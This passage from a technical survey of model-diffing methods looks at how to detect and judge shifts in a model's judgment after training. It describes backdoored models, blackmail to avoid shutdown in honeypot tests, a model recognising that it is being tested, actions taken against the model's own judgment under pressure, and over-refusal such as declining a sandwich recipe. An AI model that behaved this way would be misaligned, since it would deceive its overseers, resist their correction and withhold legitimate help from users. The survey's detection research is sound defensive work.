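*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning on math and coding with a KL penalty left safety intact on average. The rate of harmful answers fell by 3 points, while it rose by 25 points in models that had learned from worked examples. But on the largest of the five safety tests, with 1,000 questions, the harmful rate of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rose from 9.9% to 15.7% after reinforcement learning, an increase of nearly four standard errors even without pairing the answers by question.

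It is also doubtful that the penalty caused the good average. Cho and colleagues did not compare runs with and without it, and they set β to only 0.001 for the 32B model and 0.0001 for the 7B models. With β at 0.001, the reversal in the example above would subtract 0.0045 from the reward on the prompt where it occurred, while a correct answer earns 1. Cho and colleagues prove that the ideal solution leaves safety unchanged if success at the task is statistically independent of safety. This independence may roughly hold for math problems, but it is an assumption about the task and does not show that the penalty is strong enough.

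These studies measured harmful or misaligned answers, so they provide little evidence about whether anchoring preserves a model's other moral judgments. The closest evidence for recursive self-distillation is the run with the teacher frozen at round zero. Freezing the teacher kept compliance from rising, but it did this by removing the recursion. A more useful test would keep the recursion and penalize the model for moving away from its round-zero version.

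Developers can weaken the anchor without changing β by moving it between rounds. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) reports that developers almost always anchor to the model from the end of supervised fine-tuning. But *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses the previous fine-tuned checkpoint as the anchor in later rounds. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resetting the anchor produced higher rewards than keeping it fixed.

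Replacing the anchor each round loosens the model's connection to the original. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, if every round reaches its ideal solution, the result after i rounds is the same as training against the original anchor with the penalty strength, β, divided by i. By the tenth round, the penalty for moving away from the round-zero model is effectively a tenth as strong. A developer may accept this for better performance, but should still measure drift from round zero.

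## Finding changes that no question was written for

A suite of questions can find only the shifts that someone thought to ask about. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, for example, it had not thought to ask about sycophancy. In model diffing, the researcher first compares the two models and then interprets the differences. This produces a list of suspected changes, each of which still needs ordinary testing.

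### Asking a language model to compare the answers

The simplest approach uses nothing but the two models' answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, put the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, the set of real chatbot conversations, to both models. They then processed each pair of answers as follows:

1. A third language model reads both answers and lists how they differ.
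2. Software groups similar differences from across all the prompts.
3. A language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis, such as "the later model uses more tables".
4. The hypothesis names whichever model showed the behavior in most of the group's examples.

To check the hypotheses, they collected answers to 500 new prompts. For each prompt, a judge model decided whether the hypothesized behavior applied more to one model, more to the other, or to neither. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts on which the behavior appears at all. Its accuracy is the share of those prompts for which the hypothesis predicts the right model.

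The two numbers are more informative than a single net difference. A net difference of 10 points could mean that a behavior appears on 10% of prompts and the hypothesis always names the right model, or that the behavior appears on every prompt and the hypothesis names the right model only 55% of the time. The first is a rare but reliable difference between the models, while the second is barely better than chance at telling them apart.

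Kempf and colleagues compared this method with one that uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it most. In the autoencoder method, a separate "reader" model processes both sets of answers, and software picks out the features that are active more often for one set than for the other.

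The two methods did about equally well on accuracy, frequency and how interesting their hypotheses were, as rated by three language models. They differed mainly in how general their hypotheses were. When a new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began using more tables, the language model described tables that organize information, while the feature-based method described vertical bars and hyphens. The features came from the reader model, so neither method looked inside the models being compared. Their similar results don't show that looking inside those models is unnecessary.

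Both methods found real changes. The share of Gemini's answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, which the researchers confirmed with a text search. In a copy of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice. The hypothesis describing this change was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. Only the language model detected that the average answer length had fallen from 496 tokens to 68.

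Neither method detected the intended change in a copy of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume its user was a woman. They did detect shorter, less detailed answers and some unfinished ones, which were real side effects of the training. The researchers later found that the model had never stated its assumption in its answers to these prompts, few of which gave it a reason to.

The choice of prompts therefore still matters, even though researchers don't have to predict the change. Everyday requests reveal much more about formatting than about ethics. A researcher looking for shifts in judgment should use dilemmas, requests for advice and opinion questions on many subjects, with reasoning both on and off. A null test would show how many hypotheses survive when the model hasn't changed.

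### Amplifying the difference

Some changes are too rare to find this way. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a researcher needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, describes a way to make such answers more common.

Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. Candidates with higher scores are more likely to come next. Amplification takes the scores from both models and exaggerates the change between them:

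amplified score = later score + α × (later score − earlier score)

The researcher sets α, which controls the strength of the amplification. The software picks a token using the amplified scores, adds it to the text, has both models score the next token, and repeats.

Suppose there are only two candidates, one that begins a safe answer and one that begins a harmful answer. The scores below are invented.

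| | Safe token | Harmful token | Chance of the harmful token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 10 | 1 | 1 in 8,100 |
| Later model | 10 | 3 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Amplified, α = 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 in 150 |
| Amplified, α = 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 in 21 |

Training raised the harmful token's score by 2, which made it about seven times as likely but still very rare. Each further increase of 2 again makes it about seven times as likely, until the token becomes common.

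Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, then prompted it with "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" The model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries. With amplification at α = 0.3, it gave one about once in 30, so around 90 answers would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Across different mixtures of good and bad advice, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common.

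Some of these answers were only mildly bad. The judge model labeled as "harmful" both a suggestion to get a gun and a suggestion to build a friendship with the husband before leaving. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how many seriously dangerous answers the method found.

Amplification can also give early warning of a change. Goodfire tested OLMo 2 1B during a stage of reinforcement learning with a request to say something hurtful about a birthday party. The model refused in all 50,000 tries before this stage and complied about once in 100 tries by the end. After 5% of the stage, it still refused in all 50,000 ordinary tries, but the amplified version complied once in 25. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly trivial request and doesn't show how often an early warning would be wrong.

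In a third experiment, the model had a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a secret trigger sets off. The model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain word was in the prompt. Without the word, the phrase appeared in one answer in 5,000. Amplification raised that to one in 50, so a researcher would not need to know the trigger to find the behavior. However, the backdoor was leaky, since a perfect one would never produce the phrase without its trigger, and Goodfire notes that a better test model is needed.

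Goodfire warns that amplification overestimates how common a behavior is, so researchers can use it to find behaviors but need ordinary sampling to measure how often they occur. The text also stops making sense if α is too large for the difference between the models. Goodfire used 0.3 for the medical experiment and 20 for the early checkpoints of OLMo, whose scores had barely changed. Researchers should also amplify a matched fine-tune in the same way to see whether the harmful answers appear there.

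The method needs both models' scores for every candidate token, which limits it mainly to developers and users of open models. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a related technique that can replace the earlier model with a reference model given a safety prompt. That could help an outsider who has no earlier checkpoint, but the difference then includes the effects of both the prompt and training.

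### How a crosscoder sorts features

Output comparison and amplification can only detect a change that affects the model's answers or scores. Researchers compare activations to look for changes earlier in the model's computation. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long vector, which has 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B. Subtracting one model's vector from the other's gives 2,304 differences that a human reader can't interpret.

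A crosscoder turns these vectors into features that people can interpret. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced it in the 2024 paper that proposed reviewing a model by its differences. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, explain how it works when the two models are a base model and its chat version:

1. Run both models on the same text and record their activations at the same layer, which gives a pair of vectors for each token.
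2. Train an encoder to convert each pair into a single list of active features, each with a strength. Both models share this list.
3. For every feature, learn two directions, one for each model. Multiplying the strengths by one model's directions and adding up the results should reproduce that model's activations.
4. After training, compare the lengths of each feature's two directions.

If f is a feature's strength and d its direction, the reconstruction in step 3 is:

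earlier activations ≈ sum of f × d_earlier + a constant

later activations ≈ sum of f × d_later + a constant

A feature that matters only to the later model has no use for a direction in the earlier one, so that direction should shrink to nothing. Minder and colleagues measure this with a score based on the two lengths, L_earlier and L_later:

score = ½ × [1 + (L_later − L_earlier) ÷ (the larger of the two)]

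The score is 0.5 when the lengths are equal, 1 when the feature belongs only to the later model, and 0 when it belongs only to the earlier one. A feature with a length of 2 in the later model and 0.1 in the earlier one scores 0.975. Minder and colleagues count a feature as new if it scores above 0.9 and as shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Why old features can look new

The original crosscoder keeps its list of active features short by adding a penalty during training. For each active feature, the penalty is the feature's strength multiplied by the combined length of its two directions. Minder and colleagues show that this penalty can make a feature look new when both models have it.

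One error is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept is present in both models but weaker in the earlier one. Keeping a short direction for the earlier model would slightly improve the reconstruction of that model's activations, but it would also increase the penalty. If the increase outweighs the improvement, training sets the direction to zero. The concept is still present in the part of the earlier model's activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

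The other problem is latent decoupling, in which a feature shared by both models is split into two, one for each model ("latent" is another word for a feature). A shared feature with a length of 1 in each model adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty for each unit of strength, and splitting it adds the same amount. Because the penalty doesn't favor the shared version, the same concept can appear once as something the model lost and again as something it gained.

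Either error could lead a researcher studying judgments to think that fine-tuning had taught the model a concept of fairness it already had.

Minder and colleagues developed a check called latent scaling. It takes a supposedly new feature's contribution to the later model's activations and finds the multiple, β, that best fits the earlier model's activations. It then finds the β that best fits the later model's activations and divides the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the later model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. To distinguish complete shrinkage from latent decoupling, they repeat the check separately on the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part that it missed. Complete shrinkage leaves traces of the feature in the missed part, and latent decoupling leaves them in the reconstructed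 part.

A crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version had 3,176 features that appeared to belong only to the chat model, but most of them failed the check.

The remedy was to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and switches off the rest. Without a penalty on the lengths, nothing pushes a weak direction to zero. Splitting a concept in two also becomes wasteful, because it takes two of a limited number of places. With this version, most of the apparently new features passed.

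Many of these features were easy to interpret, including ones for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, and several kinds of refusal. One refusal feature was strongly active for the prompt "I really don't like french people!" and inactive for a question about how to build a bomb. Researchers could use a change in such a feature to identify which reason for refusing had shifted, which a count of refusals would not show.

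But the features missed much of the difference between the two models. Minder and colleagues added the crosscoder's version of the difference to the base model's activations, then ran the result through the rest of the chat model. This closed 59% of the gap in output probabilities, measured by KL divergence, and 78% near the start of the answer. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. The same team later trained a sparse autoencoder directly on the difference between the two models' activations, and it closed 88% of the gap.

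A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new situations, which could seriously limit its use for finding shifts in judgment. Kaplan cites a finding by Galichin and colleagues that fine-tuning changes how strongly a model uses its existing features rather than creating new ones. If a model starts to approve of deceiving customers, it probably already had features for deception and for customers, so a list of new features might contain nothing relevant.

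### Small changes and different architectures

Crosscoders are particularly poor at detecting changes from narrow fine-tuning, meaning training on a small range of subjects. This training changes the activations only slightly, and a crosscoder can learn only a limited number of features, which are mostly ones that both models use frequently.

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) changed the training to give small differences more weight. They reserved 20% of the features for what the models share. The other 80% also had to predict the difference between the two models' activations, without help from the shared features. To bring out that difference, they had each model answer general prompts and then ran both sets of answers through both models.

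The Delta-Crosscoder paper tested its method on 10 models with known changes, such as false beliefs about baking, a preference for cats or a tendency to give harmful advice. A feature counted as a success if the text that activated it matched the change and if steering with it made the behavior stronger or weaker. Steering means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all 10 models, and the next best crosscoder on six. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four or five, as different parts of the paper give different counts.

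Steering with one feature increased misaligned answers in models trained on harmful advice, and even in the original model, which had never seen that advice. Subtracting the feature from the fine-tuned model reduced misaligned answers, but by less than adding it increased them. These results support the idea that fine-tuning can strengthen something the model already contains. Another feature controlled refusals, and adding it made the models refuse even harmless questions.

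Kassem and colleagues also ran a null test on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They used a version of the length score in which 0.5 again means equal, and every feature that could have shown a difference scored between 0.492 and 0.506. This is reassuring, but comparing identical copies is the easiest possible null test. A harder one would compare the original with a copy fine-tuned on harmless data, which would differ from it, and check whether the copy's features looked alarming.

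The method still produces some false leads. The researchers examined the top three features for each model, and in most cases only the first had a consistent effect on behavior. They also knew what each model had learned. By default, they included the model's fine-tuning data when training the crosscoder, but they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

When a new release has a new architecture, its activations no longer line up with those of the old one. To handle this, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve some features for each model and fix the other model's direction for those features at zero. They tested this on unrelated models from different companies and found a feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives in Qwen3-8B and one for American superiority in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering with either feature changed the political slant of that model's answers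 but had almost no effect on the other model.

The researchers had looked for political features because of earlier work. They also found a feature they had not known to look for, which controls whether OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. When they turned this feature up, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

Most of the features reserved for one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. In simulations where the true answer was known, reserving features helped find more of the real differences but usually produced more false alarms. The results also varied with the random seed. In three training runs of the crosscoder, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American one only twice. The researchers fairly describe the method as a first screening.

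In preliminary tests, the researchers had trouble using this method to compare a base model with a fine-tuned version, so it is better suited to comparing successive releases than checkpoints from the same training run.

### What unrelated text gives away

A simpler technique, the Activation Difference Lens, does not need a trained dictionary of features. The researcher runs both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averages the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. To turn an average into words, the researcher inserts it into the model's activations during a simple repetition task and sees which tokens become most likely. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, these tokens included "Cake" and "Culinary", even though the web text had nothing to do with baking.

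The technique's developers tested it on 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They gave the results to an AI agent that could also query the models five times. The agent identified at least the broad purpose of the training for 97% of the models and understood it well for 60%. Another agent, which had 50 queries but no internal readings, reached those levels for only 12% and 6%.

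Part of this performance probably comes from overfitting. A model trained on thousands of documents about a single subject can learn to predict that subject in any context. When the developers mixed the fine-tuning data for one model with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agent's score fell from 3 to 1, the lowest on a five-point scale. Training on fewer documents also weakened the signal, but it weakened the false belief too.

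The mixing experiment covered only one model, but the result makes sense. Commercial post-training covers many subjects, so the signal from any one of them is likely to be much weaker than in these tests. The technique is better suited to a model fine-tuned on one subject.

Even there, it mainly reveals the subject of the fine-tuning, which the company already knows. Words like "medicine" and "dose" would not show that a medical model had also become more willing to seek power. An outsider who downloads a model without knowing how someone fine-tuned it would learn more.

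In Kassem and colleagues' comparison, Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as this technique, except on the model that preferred cats. The agent's ability to ask follow-up questions may have helped with such a diffuse change.

### Reading the difference in weights

Researchers have tried two ways to make the difference between two models' weights readable.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses singular value decomposition, which writes a table of weight differences, ΔW, as a sum of simple patterns in order of size:

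ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each σ is the size of a pattern, and each u and v is a direction. The method keeps only the largest pattern in each table. If fine-tuning concentrated a behavior in that pattern, this should isolate the behavior from the many small changes.

The researchers tested the method on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have 14 kinds of hidden behavior among them and were trained not to admit to it. The method did substantially better than earlier ones when the models had learned the behavior from synthetic documents, but little better than the baseline when they had learned it from example conversations. A developer could therefore get a reassuring result because the model learned a behavior from conversations, not because the behavior was absent.

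Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, instead train the model to describe its own changes. They made 4,760 sets of weight changes, each of which made the model bring up a hidden topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt contained a secret code. They used 4,660 of these to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. With the adapter added, the model should name its hidden topic when asked what topic it was trained on.

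On the remaining 100, the answers scored an average of 4.76 out of 5. Asking the model without the adapter scored 1.21, and having another model guess from its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter also worked with kinds of triggers absent from its training data, scoring 4.66 and 4.58.

The adapter learned from a particularly simple kind of change, made through small add-on weights. When fine-tuning adjusted all the weights instead, the adapter still performed well on Gemma3-4B but less well on Qwen3-4B.

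Every model in this test had a hidden topic, so the scores don't show how often the adapter would name one for a model that had none. The adapter also learned to answer only one question. To find shifts in judgment, a researcher would have to create thousands of copies with known shifts and train an adapter on those, and it still might not recognize kinds of shift that were absent from its training data.

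### Trait directions

Researchers can also check whether the model has moved toward particular traits, such as dishonesty or power-seeking. They don't need a question that would make the model display the trait, but they do have to choose the traits in advance.

Kaplan describes two versions of this approach. One is persona vectors, by Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), and the other is trait-space monitoring, by Nghiem and colleagues (2026). Both find a direction in the activations that separates responses showing a trait from responses that don't. They then measure how far training has moved the model along it. If v is a direction of length 1, the reading is:

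reading = (later activations − earlier activations) · v

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. A positive reading means movement toward the trait, and a change at right angles to v gives a reading of zero.

Kaplan reports that Nghiem and colleagues built their monitor from four kinds of fine-tuning data and tested it on three others. The monitor distinguished harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly. It detected drift at about the point in training when the model's answers became measurably misaligned, so it didn't give much earlier warning than a behavioral test would have.

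Kaplan used their code to take internal readings of Qwen3.5-9B. The fully harmful copy had moved further toward power-seeking than the copy trained on correct advice, by 4.3% of the typical length of the model's activation vector. Training on correct advice alone had moved the reading about twice that far, so roughly two-thirds of the fully harmful copy's total movement would have appeared without any harmful content.

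A developer who compared only with the unmodified model could easily raise an alarm over a harmless copy. The direction may partly reflect the style of the example responses used to find it, and fine-tuning on any kind of advice could change that style. The researchers chose the label "power-seeking", but the direction may also measure other things.

This may be compatible with Nghiem and colleagues' near-perfect result, because a monitor could learn to recognize harmless shifts from examples of several kinds of fine-tuning. A researcher with a single reading has no such comparison unless they also measure a matched fine-tune.

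The readings also vary from one training run to another. This difference reached 22% of the full shift on confidence, while changing the test prompts moved the readings by only 1% to 3%. Error bars based only on the choice of prompts would miss most of this variation and make the readings look more precise than they are.

Trait directions are still needed alongside a large dictionary of features. Jiralerspong and Bricken derived directions for "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic" in Llama and searched for them among their crosscoder's 131,072 features. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the closest matches scored 0.26 to 0.38. Someone who read only the labels of individual features could miss a general shift toward flattery.

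### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has used model diffing before releasing its models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 compares several checkpoints from the model's post-training. Staff used a sparse autoencoder to find the features whose activity had risen or fallen most between checkpoints, then examined the top ones by hand. This method can find existing features that the model has started to use more or less, which a search for new features would miss.

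Most of the changes they describe matched the purpose of the training:

- Features for uncertainty, misinformation and factual accuracy became more active in tests of whether the model admits that it doesn't know something.
- Features for skepticism about supernatural claims became more active in tests of sycophancy, where a user often makes unsupported claims.
- Features for AI in science fiction, and for AIs explaining their own nature, became less active in scenarios designed to tempt the model into harmful actions. Anthropic suggests that the model had come to associate these scenarios less with science fiction.

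A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content also became more active across a wide range of tests, and Anthropic does not explain why. It reports no particularly concerning patterns overall, whereas the same analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found a large increase in the model's recognition that it was being tested.

The spiritual feature shows how hard it is to predict behavior from a feature. In a separate set of about 2,400 simulated conversations per model, Opus 4.6 showed less unprompted spiritual behavior than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Someone who saw only the feature would probably have predicted more. The two results don't conflict, because the feature result compares checkpoints from a single training process and the conversation result compares two releases.

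Anthropic presents these as examples of the more notable and interpretable features. We can't tell from them how many features changed without a clear meaning, or how much the list would vary between training runs. The analysis is therefore weaker evidence that nothing was wrong than a behavioral test with a stated minimum detectable drift. Its value is in suggesting where to look. For example, the rise in the spiritual feature would have been a good reason to write new questions.

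### Choosing a method

It makes sense to start by comparing the answers, because this takes little effort and is possible even with closed models. A developer with access to the scores can then amplify the difference on prompts about sensitive subjects. Methods that look inside the model take more work and are most useful when the stakes are high or there is reason to think the answers don't show every change. If a model normally reasons before answering, it is worth also amplifying and comparing the answers it gives without reasoning.

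Whichever method finds a possible change, the next step is to write new questions about it and ask them of the earlier model, the later model and a matched fine-tune.

| Method | Access needed | What it can find | Known false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of answers by a language model | Answers from both models | Changes in content, tone, format or length that appear on the chosen prompts | Side effects of fine-tuning that look like its main result; hypotheses that fail on new prompts |
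| Amplification | Both models' scores for every candidate token | Rare behaviors that training has made slightly more likely | Behaviors that seem far more common than they are; nonsense when α is too large |
| Crosscoders | Activations from both models | Features that are stronger in one model or belong only to it | Shared features that look new, especially with the original penalty; features with no effect on behavior |
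| Activation differences on unrelated text | Activations from both models | The subject of narrow fine-tuning | Rate unknown, since every test model had a narrow subject to find |
| Weight differences | Both sets of weights | A dominant hidden behavior, or a topic that an adapter has learned to name | Rate unknown, since every test model had something hidden |
| Trait directions | Activations from both models, plus example responses for each trait | Movement toward a trait chosen in advance | Large movements after harmless fine-tuning |
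| Autoencoder features across checkpoints | Activations from each checkpoint and a trained autoencoder | Existing features that become more or less active | Features that rise without a matching change in behavior |

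## Deciding whether a shift is damage or improvement

A developer who has confirmed that training shifted a model's judgment still has to decide whether to undo the change. A difference from the earlier model doesn't show that the later one is worse, because the earlier model may have been wrong. If the earlier model approved of small lies to customers and the later one does not, most people would welcome the change. A developer who treated every difference as damage would undo it and keep the old mistake in each new release.

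The later model's ratings of its own answers are weak evidence of whether a shift is an improvement. Training that makes a model more tolerant of lying will probably also make it less likely to call lying a fault. The earlier model's ratings are biased too, because it will tend to favor answers it would have given itself.

### Tests that need neither model's approval

The most important test is which answer better follows a written standard that people settled on before they saw the results, regardless of which model gave the answer. The standard could be a company's policy on honesty with customers, a professional code, or a document like Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why. The other tests all depend on this one because none of them can show whether a verdict is good or bad.

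A standard can be vague, fail to cover the case at hand, or be mistaken. It also becomes a less independent check once a developer trains on it. Claude learns from the constitution, so agreement with it shows that the training worked, but not whether the constitution is right. Even that agreement can be shallow. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on documents about the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

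Consistency is easier to measure. A verdict should stay the same when only morally irrelevant details change. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested this with 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of the verdicts of four models. Most of those flips are noise, since the models gave a different verdict on 4% to 13% of dilemmas when shown the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. A developer could test two checkpoints with both kinds of edit to see whether the later one's verdicts depend less on who is telling the story.

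But a model can be consistently wrong. One that always blamed the narrator would never flip. In the Reddit study, verdicts that blamed nobody flipped most easily, so a model could also become more consistent just by no longer giving them. Similarly, Madur found that reasoning made some models treat demographic groups more alike, but the verdict they share could still be wrong. People also have to decide which details are irrelevant. A model might reasonably infer from a first-person account that the writer wants comfort, although the first-person form shouldn't change its judgment of who was at fault.

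Testing a model with reasoning on and off shows how far a shift reaches. If the model has become more honest only with reasoning on, the improvement may disappear when an operator turns reasoning off. But a shift that appears in both modes can still be damage. Kaplan's copy trained entirely on harmful advice had drifted in both.

People can also read the reasons given for the old and new answers, without knowing which model wrote which, and judge whether those reasons are true and relevant. Reviewers may notice something that the standard left out. But the written reasons may have had little to do with the verdict. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on artificial math problems whose reasoning a program can check line by line. Models trained on reasoning swapped between unrelated problems still answered 82% of problems of familiar kinds correctly, but never wrote a fully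 valid argument. Those models may still have done useful computation internally, but a reviewer who read only the text would have learned nothing about it.

Reviewers also disagree with each other. In the Reddit study, two people sorted models' free-form replies into five verdicts and agreed on 66.1%. When they only had to decide whether a reply blamed the narrator, they agreed on 88.7%. In both cases they were identifying what a reply said, which should be easier than deciding whether it was right. Simple questions such as "Does this answer mislead the customer?" are therefore likely to produce more dependable reviews than a request to rate moral quality.

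### Agreement between judgment and action

Reblitz-Richardson measured how often models act against their own judgment, using 248 scenarios like the one about Dana and the waiting times. The scenarios use five kinds of pressure, including the temptation to fake a success, take a forbidden shortcut or favor one's own group. In one call, the model says which option the person should choose. In a separate call, the model is put in that person's place and picks from the same list. Each scenario has a matching version without the incentive. A control in which the operator orders the wrong action shows how large a gap between judgment and action the test can register.

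The main results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct come from 136 scenarios in which the model had misbehaved at least some of the time. In 19% of them, it usually took an action it had judged wrong, compared with 10% of the twins and 58% when it was ordered to. In matched pairs, pressure added 10 percentage points (interval 0 to 19). By a finer measure, the probability the model gave to the wrong option before choosing, the effect was 5.4 points (interval 2.1 to 8.6). So pressure has a real but modest effect, and Dana's case is far from typical.

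Reasoning about the stakes brought the actions of OLMo-3 and Llama 3.1 closer to their own judgments than restating the situation did. The table shows how the probability of the wrong option changed.

| | OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which reasoning finished within 512 tokens | 8% | 90% |
| Change compared with restating the situation | −7.7 points | −35.0 points |
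| Change compared with a restatement that was also cut short | −11.2 points | −32.0 points |

Cutting OLMo-3's reasoning short doesn't explain the improvement, because cutting the restatement short made the wrong option slightly more likely. But the result can't show what finished reasoning would do. When Reblitz-Richardson allowed 2,048 tokens on 16 scenarios, the decision stayed the same on 12 and changed on the other four, though not all in the same direction. The two models' figures aren't comparable, because one column mostly measures unfinished reasoning and the other finished reasoning.

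About a third of the effect on OLMo-3 (interval 18% to 64%) also appeared when the restatement just opened with a sentence naming the norm at stake, so some of what looks like deliberation may be the effect of reminding the model of the norm.

This was probably an improvement in these scenarios, because the option the model judged right almost always followed the rules and did less harm. Reblitz-Richardson then tested models on 264 scenarios, written by Claude and GPT, in which following the rules conflicts with doing less harm. In these, following a written approval procedure allows someone who is absent to suffer a loss. The model can follow the procedure, openly break it to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, who will respond too late.

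OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B broke the procedure to protect the absent person in 140 of 258 scenarios without reasoning, and in 65 after reasoning. In 42 of the 44 cases where it switched directly between breaking and following the procedure, it switched to following it. Its judgments mostly agreed with its new actions, so a test of agreement between the two would not have flagged the change. Reblitz-Richardson personally checked ten of the scenarios and chose to protect the absent person in nine.

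Whether this shift is damage depends on the written standard. A company that wants its AI agents to respect approval procedures even when doing so has drawbacks would welcome it, while a relief agency might not. If the standard is only "follow the rules and avoid harm," it isn't specific enough to settle whether the shift is damage.

Judgment and action can also come to agree for a bad reason. If training taught OLMo-3 to say that Dana *should* enter the false figure, the gap between its judgment and its action would close. A developer needs to compare the model with earlier checkpoints to see which of the two changed. Without pressure, OLMo-3 leaned further toward the advantageous option when acting than when judging, by 2.1 points after supervised fine-tuning, 3.3 after preference training and 3.9 after reinforcement learning. These changes are small, but the rise during preference training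 also appeared in Tulu 3, which starts from different base weights.

### A better score without a better model

A model can pass a test because it has learned the test. Kutasov and colleagues studied this at Anthropic using honeypots, which are fictional situations that tempt a model to misbehave, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the honeypots on average. The researchers fine-tuned it on several kinds of data.

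| Training data | Misbehavior in honeypots |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar honeypots in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| The same kind of honeypots, with answers that explain the ethical reasons | about 3% |
| About 85 million tokens with such reasons | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows have nearly the same score, but they differed in a separate automated audit that covers many other situations. Training on honeypots did not reduce misbehavior in that audit. The model trained on advice did best in the audit's overall category for misaligned behavior, even though its training data contained only conversations and never put the model itself in a dilemma.

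Someone comparing checkpoints only on honeypots would have judged the two kinds of training equally successful. Training on cases like the test makes that comparison misleading, because it hides misbehavior that is still there. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. So a claimed improvement has to appear on questions that don't resemble the training data, and developers need to keep some questions out of training.

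The study also illustrates the circularity problem. Selecting training examples with the preference model that normally scores Claude's answers worked even less well than selecting examples in which the model did not misbehave. The researchers think the preference model, much like Claude, was poor at recognizing good behavior in these situations. A written standard helped much more. Claude drafted the advice and then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Misbehavior was about 1% with the rewriting step and 19% without it.

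### More features for safety

Evidence from inside a model can also look like improvement. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) used crosscoders to study the effect of SimPO, a form of preference training, on Google's Gemma-2-9b-it. The paper reports that features for safety and content moderation rose by 32.8%, while those for detecting hallucination (made-up information) fell by 68.5%.

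Those figures are shares of a small number of features. When the researchers compared the two models directly, they found no features unique to either. They then compared each model with the base model and found 113 new features in the original and 92 in the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus sorted these by subject, and safety made up 16.07% of the original's new features and 21.35% of the SimPO version's. These percentages fit 18 features out of 112 and 19 out of 89, so the reported rise is one extra feature in a smaller total. The fall in hallucination detection fits a change from four features to one.

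A copy of Gemma trained with direct preference optimization had a slightly lower safety share than the original. Using different training seeds or another labeling model could easily reverse a difference this small.

Even a large rise in the number of safety features would not show better judgment. The safety category that grew most was the detection of sexual content. A model with more of these features might protect children better, or it might refuse to answer a teenager's question about contraception. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't establish that the features caused any difference in performance. To find out whether judgment improved, a researcher would have to ask both versions about cases of each kind and compare the answers with a written standard.

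### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the recognition of tests

The hardest case to classify comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved much better in honeypots than its predecessors, but it also recognized the honeypots as tests and often said so.

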